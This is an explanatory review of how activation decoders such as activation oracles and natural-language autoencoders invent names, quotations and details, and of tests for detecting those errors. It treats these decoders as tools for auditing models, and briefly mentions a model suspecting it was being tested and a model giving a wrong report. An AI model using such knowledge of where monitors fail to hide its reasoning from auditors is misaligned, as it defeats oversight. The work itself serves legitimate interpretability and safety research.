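# Why text decoders of language-model activations invent content, and how to detect it

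## How a model's activations are turned into text

A language model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes with them. Several methods in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, use a second language model, a decoder, to describe an activation in plain English. The descriptions usually match the general subject of the text but often get its details wrong. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chalnev gave the model Qwen3-8B a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, then passed the activation at the word "She" to a decoder. The decoder described Sarah giving away marbles, which is correct about a female character giving away countable objects but wrong about her name and what the objects are.

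Safety researchers want text descriptions of activations because activations can hold information that a model's written answers leave out, for instance that the model has identified a conversation as a test. A description's reliability depends on where its words come from, which varies by type of decoder.

### Layers, positions and activations

A model such as Qwen3-8B first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one, the token's embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of layer ℓ as a sum:

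activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other token positions. The MLP part, a small network that works on each position separately, transforms the information at that position and often retrieves facts that the model learned in training. Each layer adds to a running total at each position, so any single activation can be identified by its layer and token position.

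Attention allows the activation at "She" to carry information about Alice, whose name appears earlier in the text. The activation cannot carry information about later words, because the model processes text from left to right. We do not know in advance how much information about the earlier text remains in that one list of numbers.

The older tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from an activation, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A decoder writes free text instead, so it can describe properties that nobody thought to test for, but it can also describe things that the activation doesn't contain.

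### Patching an activation into a prompt

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) showed that a language model can describe activations without extra training. Their procedures are nearly the same. The researchers run the model under study, called the target model, on some text and copy one activation. They then start a second run on a different prompt, such as a placeholder followed by "Please repeat the previous message". At a chosen layer of this run, they replace the placeholder's activation with the copy, and the model writes its answer as if the placeholder had been a real message.

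Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the technique to trace how Vicuna 13B processes a name. They decoded the activation at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from different layers. The activations from the first two layers were decoded as a country in the United Kingdom, and those from layers 4 and 5 as a royal title. The activation from layer 6 was decoded as a description of Diana herself, with her years of birth and death, her marriage and her humanitarian work. By that layer, the model had evidently combined "Wales" with the words before it.

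*Patchscopes* warns that the layers that run after the patch can add information, so the layer-6 activation may not have contained the year 1961. Once a model has recovered the name Diana, it can supply the rest from what it learned in training. The same caution applies to the paper's comparison with probes. Patching did significantly better on six of twelve tasks, and it recovered a company's chief executive from the activation at the company's name 48% of the time, against 5% for a probe. But a trial counted as a success if any choice of insertion layer produced the right answer within 20 tokens, and the later layers could have supplied some of the information.

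Chen and colleagues met the problem in another form. An activation might come out as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" when it holds only "Mount Everest", the rest being what a language model tends to write after those two words. They therefore gave each word tᵢ of a description a relevancy score:

score(tᵢ) = P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words)

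Suppose "Mount" has a probability of 0.6 with the activation in place and almost zero without it. Its score is then about 0.6. After "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", the word "attraction" is nearly certain with or without the activation, so its score is close to zero. The score separates words that depend on the activation from words that merely continue the sentence, but it doesn't measure whether the words in the first group are true.

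### Decoders trained on questions and answers

A model interprets activations inserted into its prompt rather poorly without training, so the next step was to train it. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) named the task of answering open-ended questions about activations and built a training set for it. They put an instruction before a prompt, for example to adopt a certain personality, and had a GPT model write questions and answers about that instruction. They then patched the target model's activations into a copy of that model and fine-tuned the copy to give the right answers.

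Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the diet. They trained on about a million examples of three types:

- questions about hidden instructions, from the dataset of Pan and colleagues;
- yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether a film review is positive;
- context prediction, in which the decoder receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce the tokens just before or just after them.

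The resulting decoder is called an activation oracle. Its prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question in ordinary English. At each placeholder, the method scales v, the activation to be decoded, to the same length as the oracle's own activation h and adds it to h: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖. Replacing h with v, as in LatentQA, had made the activations grow too large during training.

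These decoders differ little in how they receive the activation. In the comparison in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), all four receive it at one or more placeholders within the first two blocks of the network. Their training differs more. Context prediction teaches an oracle to recover the words around an activation, and the oracle can then answer many questions from those words alone.

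Training on questions and answers is also limited because every training example needs a known correct answer. Nobody knows the correct answers for most activations, so the examples come from settings where an instruction or a label already provides them.

### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder, or NLA, does without the key. An autoencoder in general is a network that squeezes its input into a compact code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In an NLA the code is a piece of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, train two copies of the target model together. The verbalizer goes from activation to text and the reconstructor from text back to activation. One round of training runs as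 follows:

1. The target model reads a passage, and the researchers take its activation h at one layer and one position, rescaled to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt.
3. The verbalizer samples a description, typically four or five short snippets.
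4. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one under study, reads the description without the passage. A learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ of the original.
5. The squared distance between h and ĥ is the error. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to shrink it, and the verbalizer receives a reward that is higher the smaller the error.

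The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer's weights affect the error only through the discrete words it chooses, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains its baseline NLA on layer 24 of a small model, Qwen3-8B, for 500 such rounds, with groups of eight descriptions. No step of the training compares a description with the passage that produced the activation.

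Both halves work to reduce one quantity, the average error over many activations and sampled descriptions:

L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ]

Because the raw number means little, researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of a lazy system that always guesses the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ] / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

For example, if the only two activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each to the average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.6, 0.8) for the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40. Their mean is 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52. Perfect recovery would give 1, and guessing the average every time would give 0. Anthropic's NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. *Natural Language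 Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this measure compares vectors, not claims.

Training from plain copies of the target model failed. The verbalizer had never received a mid-network activation in place of a word's embedding, so it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, which trains both halves with supervision on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and it also sets the finished decoder's style and some of its tendencies. On the open model Gemma-3-27B, the subsequent joint training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

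The other safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the warm start. The loss doesn't require readable English. Gibberish would do just as well if the reconstructor had learned to turn it into the right vector, and some early runs without the warm start did degenerate into garbled text while their FVE went up. The penalty lowers the reward as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This keeps the descriptions in ordinary prose, but it helps keep them accurate only insofar as the warm-start model was accurate.

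Chalnev independently arrived at the same design, as the Anthropic paper acknowledges, and used it to build the decoder that turned Alice into Sarah. Chalnev's version warms up on LatentQA questions and on predicting nearby tokens instead of summaries, and it limits descriptions to 128 tokens. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something similar in 2023 under the name Consistency Lens. Anthropic's and Chalnev's systems were built separately, but both produce descriptions with the right theme and the wrong details, which suggests that the problem isn't caused by one team's code.

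### What a decoded claim can be about

Calling a claim in a decoding "false" can mean three things, depending on what the claim is about.

A claim in a decoder's description may be about the input text. For example, Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes an NLA description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that never contained it. Anyone with the prompt can check such a claim directly. No other kind of claim allows this, so nearly all measurements of decoder accuracy test claims about the input text.

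A claim may also be about what the activation encodes, which the input text doesn't reliably show. Alice's name is in the word problem, but the activation at "She" may not encode it, so a decoder that wrote "Alice" might have guessed. Chalnev describes a worse case, in which the activation comes from the middle of a calculation. A capable decoder can recover the arithmetic problem from it, solve the problem itself and report the result, and someone reading the output couldn't tell whether the target model had solved it too. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction for probes, between a property that a representation encodes and one that a powerful enough probe can merely compute from it. An activation can also contradict the input text. If the target model misread a passage, it might encode the wrong name, and a decoder that reported that name would describe the activation correctly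 even though the text says otherwise.

Researchers can check this kind of claim indirectly by planting the answer. In one test, they fine-tune a model to play the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word that it never writes. The word is in none of the prompts, so a decoder cannot find it by reconstructing them. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle recovered the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. NLAs can also recover the word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave a verbalizer the difference between a Taboo model's activations and those of the original model, and it produced the secret word for most of the models. Decoders therefore sometimes pick up information that is absent from the text.

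Claims about how a model is reasoning, such as that it is planning a rhyme or believes it is being tested, are the ones auditors most want and the hardest to check. Even a correct reading of an activation does not establish them, because the activation can contain leftover information that no later layer uses. Researchers usually test such claims by changing the internal state and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention provided good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step, which reading the activation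 alone could not have done. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their figures on false claims cover claims about the input text, not the model's thinking. Anthropic concedes that the same kind of error could affect claims about reasoning, where it would be harder to catch.

### Omission, vagueness and invention

The Sarah example contains a specific, fluently stated detail that is false. Researchers call this confabulation or hallucination. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a stranger example. The original text states that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man named Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identifies the topic as a person's real full name, but gives that name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames end somewhat like Grizzell, so the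 description may preserve some trace of its spelling.

Lek and colleagues count such errors by having a judge model split each description into single claims and compare them with the source text. A claim is supported if the text states or implies it, contradicted if the text rules it out, and unsupported if the text does neither. The invented surnames are contradicted. An unsupported claim can still be correct. In a Taboo game, for example, the prompt never mentions the secret word, so a decoder that correctly produced it would be marked as making an unsupported claim.

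Vagueness is a different failing from invention. "A female character gives some objects to someone" would have been true of Chalnev's word problem and of thousands of others. A vague decoder scores well on any count of false claims, but its output may still be useless to an auditor. One failing can also turn into the other. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the oracles' answers were often too vague to prove wrong, and when pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently invented them.

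An omission is information that the activation holds but the description leaves out. Readers can't detect one from the description alone, so they need another way to examine the activation. Chalnev fed Qwen3-8B expressions such as "4 * 7 = " and decoded the activation at the final space. For two-digit products, the description never contained the exact answer in 50 trials. It contained the correct first digit 52% of the time, but some of that may be luck, because the decoder mostly wrote numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15 whatever the product was. A linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time, so the activations contained that digit even when the description omitted it.

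## False claims in Anthropic's decodings of Claude Opus 4.6

In the May 2026 paper that introduced NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how often the descriptions are wrong. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on text like that used to train language models, such as a passage about Korean historical records. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then picked out the claims in each description that could be checked against the text. Haiku judged whether each claim was true of the text, how specific it was and how closely it related to the text's subject.

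The researchers report that Haiku is generally reliable as a judge but sometimes puts a claim in the wrong category. The choice of text probably matters more when applying the results to safety work. The study tested the decoder on ordinary text, which also made up about 95% of the NLA's training text. The rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. Auditors mostly decode conversations and coding sessions, where the error rate could be different.

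### Themes, names and details

The claims in the description of the Korean passage varied in specificity. One claim, about the theme, was that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, which ruled Korea from 1392 to 1897. Another, about an entity, was that the text mentions Jungjong, a sixteenth-century Joseon king. The most specific claims concern details, such as supposed quotations from the text.

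Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were true more often than claims about specifics. A later forum post by other researchers gives these shares for the Opus 4.6 NLA:

| Level of claim | Example | Share judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about Joseon historical records | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a man named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

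Nearly all of the drop in accuracy is between themes and entities, so the names in a description are hardly more reliable than its quotations. Anthropic reads NLA descriptions for their themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before relying on them. But more than a third of the claims about themes were false, so a theme in a single description is still weak evidence.

One false claim in the NLA's output was that the Korean passage refers to the Joseon Wangjo Sillok (the Korean title of the dynasty's official annals). The passage was about Korean historical records but did not refer to that work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar error, in which a text refers to a dynasty and the description includes a particular king who doesn't appear in the text. Both times the decoder got the category right but added a well-known member of it. Someone who knows Korean history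 would find either claim believable without the text at hand.

In a second example from the paper, one description mixes true and false claims. Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the researchers decoded the activation at the line break. The description correctly identified playful verse about an animal and a carrot. It also quoted a header, "Foolish poetry!", and a request for help with rhymes, neither of which was in the prompt. Another quotation, "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it", is a near paraphrase of the real line. The invented line about a white jacket, from the same description, has no connection to the prompt.

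The description also gave the last word before the line break as "rabbit", although the line ends in "grab it". The claim is false, but Opus 4.6 went on to end the couplet with "rabbit", and the researchers could often change that ending by steering the model with an edited description. The decoder had apparently picked up a planned word and reported it as already written. A count of false claims about the text can therefore include claims that contain real information about the model.

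### Why the false claims stay on topic

Most of the false claims in the study were at least somewhat related to the text. The reconstruction reward is one reason to expect this. Mentioning the Sillok moves the reconstructor's output towards the activations that Korean court history produces, which include the true one, while mentioning a baseball team would move it elsewhere. A wrong name from the right subject therefore lowers the verbalizer's reward only slightly, and may even score better than no name.

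The verbalizer can also supply such names itself. It began as a copy of Opus 4.6, which was trained on a great deal of text about Korea and learned which kings and chronicles tend to appear in texts about the Joseon dynasty. If the activation conveys only "Joseon records", the verbalizer can produce the Sillok from that training.

Chalnev found the same pattern in the decoder that turned Alice into Sarah. The decoder often kept the structure of events but replaced the people and objects. At one full stop in the word problem, it wrote "he" where the text has "she" and guessed that there were 5, 6 or 10 apples. At another, it correctly described someone who had a number of things, lost some and then gained some.

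Chalnev did not calculate a rate of false claims, but did run a retrieval test. The decoder described each of 1,000 activations, and its partner model turned each description back into an activation. In 95.7% of cases, the rebuilt activation was closer to its own original than to any of the other 999. So a decoder that regularly gets names and numbers wrong can still produce text that distinguishes one activation from 999 others. Chalnev concluded that the test confirms that the round trip from activation to text and back works, but does not show that the descriptions are good.

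In some of these errors, such as writing "he" for "she", the activation may well have held the right answer. Chalnev compared the decoder with linear probes on six yes-or-no tasks. GPT-5 answered each question using the decoder's description and figures showing which tokens of the description the partner model had weighted most heavily. One task was to identify the gender of the person in a short biography. From the activation at the last token, the probe was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for GPT-5.

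Another task was to identify the language of a text. The descriptions did no better than chance, at 50.7%, while the probe scored 99.5%. Chalnev had trained the decoder only on English text, and a version trained on several languages reached 78.5%. A decoder's error rate therefore depends partly on its training text, and changing that text could change the rate even if the target model stayed the same.

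### Deleting claims one at a time

Because an NLA includes a reconstructor, it offers a way to test a claim without looking at the text. A claim that doesn't reflect the activation should contribute little to rebuilding it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore deleted single claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. If z is a description, c one of its claims and R the reconstructor, the cost of deleting c is

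Δ(c) = ‖h − R(z without c)‖² − ‖h − R(z)‖²

A large positive value means that the claim helped to rebuild h. A value near zero means that removing the claim made little difference, and a negative value means that the reconstruction was better without it.

Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. In the Korean example, deleting the false reference to the Sillok would tend to raise the error less than deleting a true claim about Joseon records, but more than deleting an unrelated false claim. These results hold on average but are noisy in individual texts, and the researchers call the reconstructor a weak verifier of single claims.

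A real average difference can be almost useless for judging a single claim. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that deleting a true claim raises the error by 0.010 on average and deleting a false one raises it by 0.005, and that the increases in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.020. The average increase is then twice as large for true claims. But if we pick one true and one false claim at random, deleting the true one causes the larger increase only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

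Making one claim in a description false barely changes the reconstruction error. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures this error as the angle between the rebuilt and the original activation. Changing one claim to a false one, while keeping the text fluent, increased the angle by 0.06 degrees, whereas substituting the description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

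Šekrst and Geld argue that the deletion test measures how close a claim is to the text's content, not whether it is true. If the reconstructor responded to truth, they reason, it should respond to all false claims alike, whether or not they relate to the text. If closer claims count for more, true claims should rank first, because they are on average the closest, followed by related false claims and then unrelated ones. The results fit this reading well, but they don't rule out some additional sensitivity to truth, since the true claims in the study were also close to the text.

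Two features of the descriptions make the test even harder to interpret. First, claims about themes are more often true than claims about details, and themes may also contribute more to the reconstruction. Some of the gap between true and false claims could therefore come from how specific they are. A fair comparison would match claims by specificity, for example by comparing true names with false names. Second, the descriptions are repetitive. In the couplet example, "rabbit" appears in nearly every part of the description, so deleting one sentence that mentions it leaves several others. The deletion could have almost no effect on the reconstruction even though the word matters a great deal.

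Another experiment in the paper gives more direct evidence that false claims can help reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and measured the change in FVE to find out whether the two halves of the NLA had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made little difference, but making them coherent by removing contradictions lowered the FVE substantially.

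The researchers attribute the loss to the removal of information, which they had expected. When two claims contradict each other, at least one must be false, so if removing contradictions loses information, some of that information was probably in false claims. Several wrong guesses can together indicate something that none of them states correctly, as the three invented surnames for Di'Jonn Grizzell may have done.

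### Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues place more trust in claims that appear at several token positions. To test whether this is justified, they decoded the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final token's description also appeared in the descriptions from the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

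A plausible reason for this is that a verbalizer picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. If an activation doesn't determine a character's name, the verbalizer may write Sarah at one token and Emily at the next. A name that the activations do hold should recur. Recurrence would then distinguish what the verbalizer can read from what it invents.

This reasoning assumes that errors at different positions are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that. The last ten tokens of a text share almost all of their preceding context, and attention can copy the same information to each of them. The same verbalizer, with the same general knowledge, then decodes ten similar activations. If it tends to fill in missing information in a particular way, it will tend to do so at every position.

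An auditor who judges claims by how often they recur could trust a false claim about the Sillok over a true one about an official. Suppose that the activations at all ten tokens convey "Joseon records", that the text names no chronicle, and that the verbalizer adds the Sillok 60% of the time. When the false claim appears at the final token, it will also appear at about five of the nine earlier positions. Now suppose that the text mentions a minor official, whose name the activations encode only weakly, and that the verbalizer recovers the name 20% of the time. That true claim will appear at only about two of the nine earlier positions.

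In Chalnev's arithmetic test, the decoder repeated the same few wrong numbers across activations from different problems, even though those activations have less in common than activations from neighbouring tokens in one text. The repetition reflected the decoder's tendency to produce those numbers and was not evidence about the sums.

A shared error can also come from the target model, if Opus 4.6 encodes the wrong name early in a passage and later activations all repeat it. An auditor could then trust the repeated claim as evidence of what the model represented, but not of what the text contained.

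How often a claim recurs may also partly reflect how specific it is. A theme such as Korean history applies to every token in the passage, while a quotation may be relevant to only a few. Themes are also true more often. Pooling all claims would therefore make recurring claims look more accurate even if recurrence did not predict accuracy among equally specific claims. Comparing names only with names would remove this problem.

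To check for stock answers, an auditor who finds the Sillok at eight of ten positions could decode other passages about the Joseon dynasty that never mention it. If the Sillok appears just as often in those decodings, the repetition is weak evidence about the first passage. If it appears much less often, something specific to the first passage probably caused the repetition.

A claim that doesn't recur across tokens is not necessarily false. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions decoded from tokens right next to that remark did not mention the suspicion. In another case, references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave a wrong report, and the researchers took them to reflect something real at that moment. Requiring claims to recur would discard information that appears only briefly in the model's activations.

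### Agreement with sparse autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the descriptions with the output of a sparse autoencoder, an older interpretability tool that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a language or a type of document. People or models label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

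Comparing a verbalizer's claims with a sparse autoencoder's output has an advantage over checking them against the text, because the verbalizer and the autoencoder both start from the activation. The autoencoder is also less able to invent content, because it applies a simple operation to the activation, whereas the verbalizer is a whole language model that can add made-up details to what it receives.

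The researchers found strong agreement between the features and the descriptions, but say it is hard to measure precisely because the descriptions often make more specific claims than the features capture. This limits what the agreement can show about confabulation. For example, an active feature for Korean history would fit the true claim that the passage is about Joseon records and the false claim about the Sillok equally well. A description can therefore agree strongly with the features and still contain many false details, as happened in this study.

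The feature labels can be wrong too. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label counts as good if it predicts when a feature will be active, so a label can pass by naming something that merely tends to occur with the feature's real content. The comparison is most useful for themes. It can confirm that an activation has something to do with Korean history, but features are usually too coarse to help with names and quotations, where most of the errors lie.

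### Where the false claims come from

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial at the start of training and stayed roughly flat. Further training might be expected to lower it if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. The descriptions did become more informative during training, with the Opus 4.6 NLA's score on questions about properties of the text rising from 83% to 86%, but their writing quality declined steadily.

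The rate of false claims did not rise during reinforcement learning, so the researchers consider it less likely that this training directly encourages confabulation. It could do so in principle, because an invented detail that moves the reconstruction in the right direction earns the verbalizer a higher reward. Lek and colleagues, however, did find a rising rate when they trained NLAs on three smaller open models.

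Šekrst and Geld conclude instead from the flat rate that reconstruction exerts no pressure towards accuracy. Both conclusions may be too strong, because the overall rate could stay flat if training made the claims at each level more accurate but also made the descriptions more specific. At the shares in the table above, a description with three claims about themes, one about an entity and one about a detail would have 49% true claims on average, compared with 34% for a description with one claim about a theme, two about entities and two about details.

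How training assigns rewards could also explain why the rate didn't fall. The verbalizer gets a single score for a whole description, so the effects of the other text can easily mask the small penalty for one false name. The penalty for drifting from the warm start discourages large changes in how the verbalizer writes. When the activation doesn't contain the right name, the verbalizer can only leave the false one out, which lowers the reward if that name is related to the right one and helps the reconstructor even slightly.

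A high rate of false claims from the beginning suggests that the warm start is a cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this stage inevitably introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 a piece of text and asked it to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words. They told it to be specific and precise and invited it to include examples from the text. The verbalizer then learned to write the same list from the activation alone.

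The paper's sample of this training data is also about the Joseon dynasty. The text describes the arrest of court officials in 1519 and breaks off partway through the word "Joseon". Opus 4.5 could read the passage, and its summary gives the exact date of the arrests and quotes two phrases from earlier in the text. The verbalizer had only the activation at the last token, which very likely contained the subject but may not have contained the date or the quotations.

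Supervised training still rewards the verbalizer for reproducing the date. When the activation doesn't supply one, the verbalizer does best by writing a likely date, and over many such examples it would learn to include specifics whether or not it can read them from the activation. This mechanism is an inference from the design of the warm start, and it would explain why the false claims are so often names and quotations.

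Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list another limitation consistent with this account, which is that the verbalizer, because it is a full language model, can infer things the activation doesn't store. If that happened here, the verbalizer would have learned from the warm start to name sources when describing a historical text, and the Joseon Wangjo Sillok would have come from Opus 4.6's knowledge of Korea.

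## Invented patient names: what a decoder writes when a detail is missing

If the Sillok came from the verbalizer's general knowledge, other decoders should make similar additions whenever an answer needs a detail that the activation doesn't supply. Medical summaries are a good way to check this, because every patient has a name and a wrong one is easy to spot. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* reports a test in which three decoders invented a name for 87% to 99% of the summaries they were asked about.

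### Ten patients in 250 sentences

The researchers started from notes that medical examinees had written about ten fictitious patients, such as Dillon Cleveland, a 17-year-old with palpitations. For each patient, they had Qwen3-32B rewrite 25 notes as single sentences giving the name, age, sex, main complaint and one further finding, such as a medication. About a quarter of the sentences lacked the further finding, so the researchers excluded them when scoring that detail. Llama-3.1-8B then processed each sentence, and the decoders received only the activation from the last token. The sentences average 31 tokens and begin with the name, so a decoder could recover the name only if the model still represented it at the end of the sentence.

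Two of the three decoders were an activation oracle and a LatentQA decoder. The third, UAV, comes from *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), a paper by largely the same team. UAV can use one model to describe another's activations, because a small network called an adapter converts each activation into 64 vectors of the kind the decoder normally receives for words. In training, the adapter first learns to produce vectors from which the decoder, which is kept fixed, can reproduce the source text. Then the adapter and decoder both learn to answer questions about the text.

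For the clinical test, all three decoders were built on Llama-3.1-8B itself. The researchers had retrained them on the same 165,760 short texts, which included Wikipedia openings, news, scientific abstracts, tweets and chatbot requests. Each text came with one question about its gist and one about a detail. The results therefore apply to these retrained versions and may differ for the decoders that other teams released.

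A name counted as right if it included the patient's first or last name, and as invented if it was another name, an initial or a placeholder. An age counted as right if it was within two years of the patient's actual age. GPT-4.1-mini scored the complaints and findings, and those two columns show average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row shows the results for Qwen3-32B when it answered the same questions with no text.

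| Decoder | Name right | Name invented | Age right | Sex right | Complaint | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| No text | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The decoders got some information from the activations. They almost always gave the right sex, and their answers about the complaint earned about half marks, far above the 0.11 that Qwen3-32B scored without any text. Their ages were only somewhat better than guesses, and they almost never recovered the additional finding. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* found a similar pattern on Wikipedia facts. Two judge models rated 64% and 70% of UAV's answers at least partly right about the topic, but 30% and 24% at least partly right about the details. Those figures are close to the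 shares for themes and details in Anthropic's study, although the two studies measured different things.

Because there are only ten patients, the few correct names are weaker evidence than they seem. LatentQA's 9% is about 22 summaries, fewer than the 25 for each patient. One of the ten is a Mr Smith. If all 25 of his summaries use that name, a decoder that always answered "Smith" would be right 10% of the time, more often than any of the three decoders tested. The paper doesn't break the correct names down by patient, so we can't tell how many were lucky guesses.

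The 87% to 99% figures for invented names include answers such as "Mr. A", which are unlikely to mislead an auditor, so the share of believable false names is lower by an unknown amount.

### Why training produces a name anyway

A decoder trained on questions learns by giving the correct answer a higher probability. If h is the activation, x the question and y the correct answer, training reduces the loss

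L = −E[ log q(y | h, x) ]

where q is the probability that the decoder assigns. Take all the training examples that look alike to the decoder, with the same question and activations that it can't tell apart. The loss over this group is lowest when q(y | h, x) equals the share of the group in which y is the correct answer. A well-trained decoder's probabilities therefore match how often each answer was correct in training.

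Bayes' rule shows what happens to a name that the activation doesn't hold:

p(name | h) = p(h | name) · p(name) / p(h)

If the model would have produced the same activation h whatever the patient was called, p(h | name) is the same for every name. It then cancels out of Bayes' rule, leaving p(name | h) = p(name), the name's frequency in training. In practice an activation usually carries some relevant information, such as that the patient is a woman, so the decoder writes a name that is common for women in similar texts. This placeholder filling doesn't require a fault in the training, because a common name is the decoder's best prediction when it must name someone and has no better information.

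Suppose 1,000 training questions ask for a woman's name and the decoder can't tell their activations apart. The answer is Smith in 60 cases, Jones in 40 and Brown in 30, and the other 870 women all have different names. The decoder learns to give Smith a probability of 6%, Jones 4%, Brown 3% and each of the others 0.1%.

If the decoder always writes the most likely name, it writes "Smith" for every one of these women. That name is right 6% of the time, and an auditor who reads many decodings will see it repeatedly.

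If the decoder samples from its probabilities instead, it mostly writes rare names, usually a different one each time. The chance of being right is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.06² + 0.04² + 0.03² + 870 × 0.001², or about 0.7%. Sampling gives more wrong answers in this example, but they are easier to detect because two samples would agree only 0.7% of the time. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement among twenty sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence when an oracle had to answer in free text. Agreement between samples, like the recurrence of a claim at neighbouring tokens, is less informative when one stock answer dominates.

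The decoder in this example never writes "not stated" because that was never a correct answer in its training. If we add 100 questions whose correct answer is "not stated", and their activations look like those of the other questions, that answer gets a probability of 100/1,100, or 9.1%, while Smith drops to 5.5%. A decoder that writes its most likely answer would then write "not stated" every time. Because the probability is spread over many names, even a small share of "not stated" examples can outweigh the most common name.

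The real decoders had no such examples to learn from. The instructions for generating their training questions required the text to support every answer, and the researchers kept only texts with a complete pair of questions and answers. On ordinary test texts, the three decoders answered rather than refused at least 99.9% of the time.

Adding training questions that the text doesn't answer would only partly help. The clinical summaries all state the patient's name, so the correct answer for a similar summary in training would be the name, even if the activation no longer held it. To teach a decoder to abstain in these cases, the researchers would need to know which details each activation holds, and they can't learn that from the source text.

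### Which names appear

None of the papers on these decoders counts how often each invented name occurs. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* prints answers for three of the clinical summaries, and all nine names are wrong:

| Patient | UAV | Activation oracle | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Montgomery, 44 | Ms. Smith, 45 | NAME_1, 45 | Ms. Smith, 45 |
| Mrs Wicks, 67 | Mrs. GD, 72 | Mrs. G, 45 | Mrs. G, 55 |
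| Mr Smith, 17 | Paul St. John, 17 | NAME_1, 35 | Mr. A, 35 |

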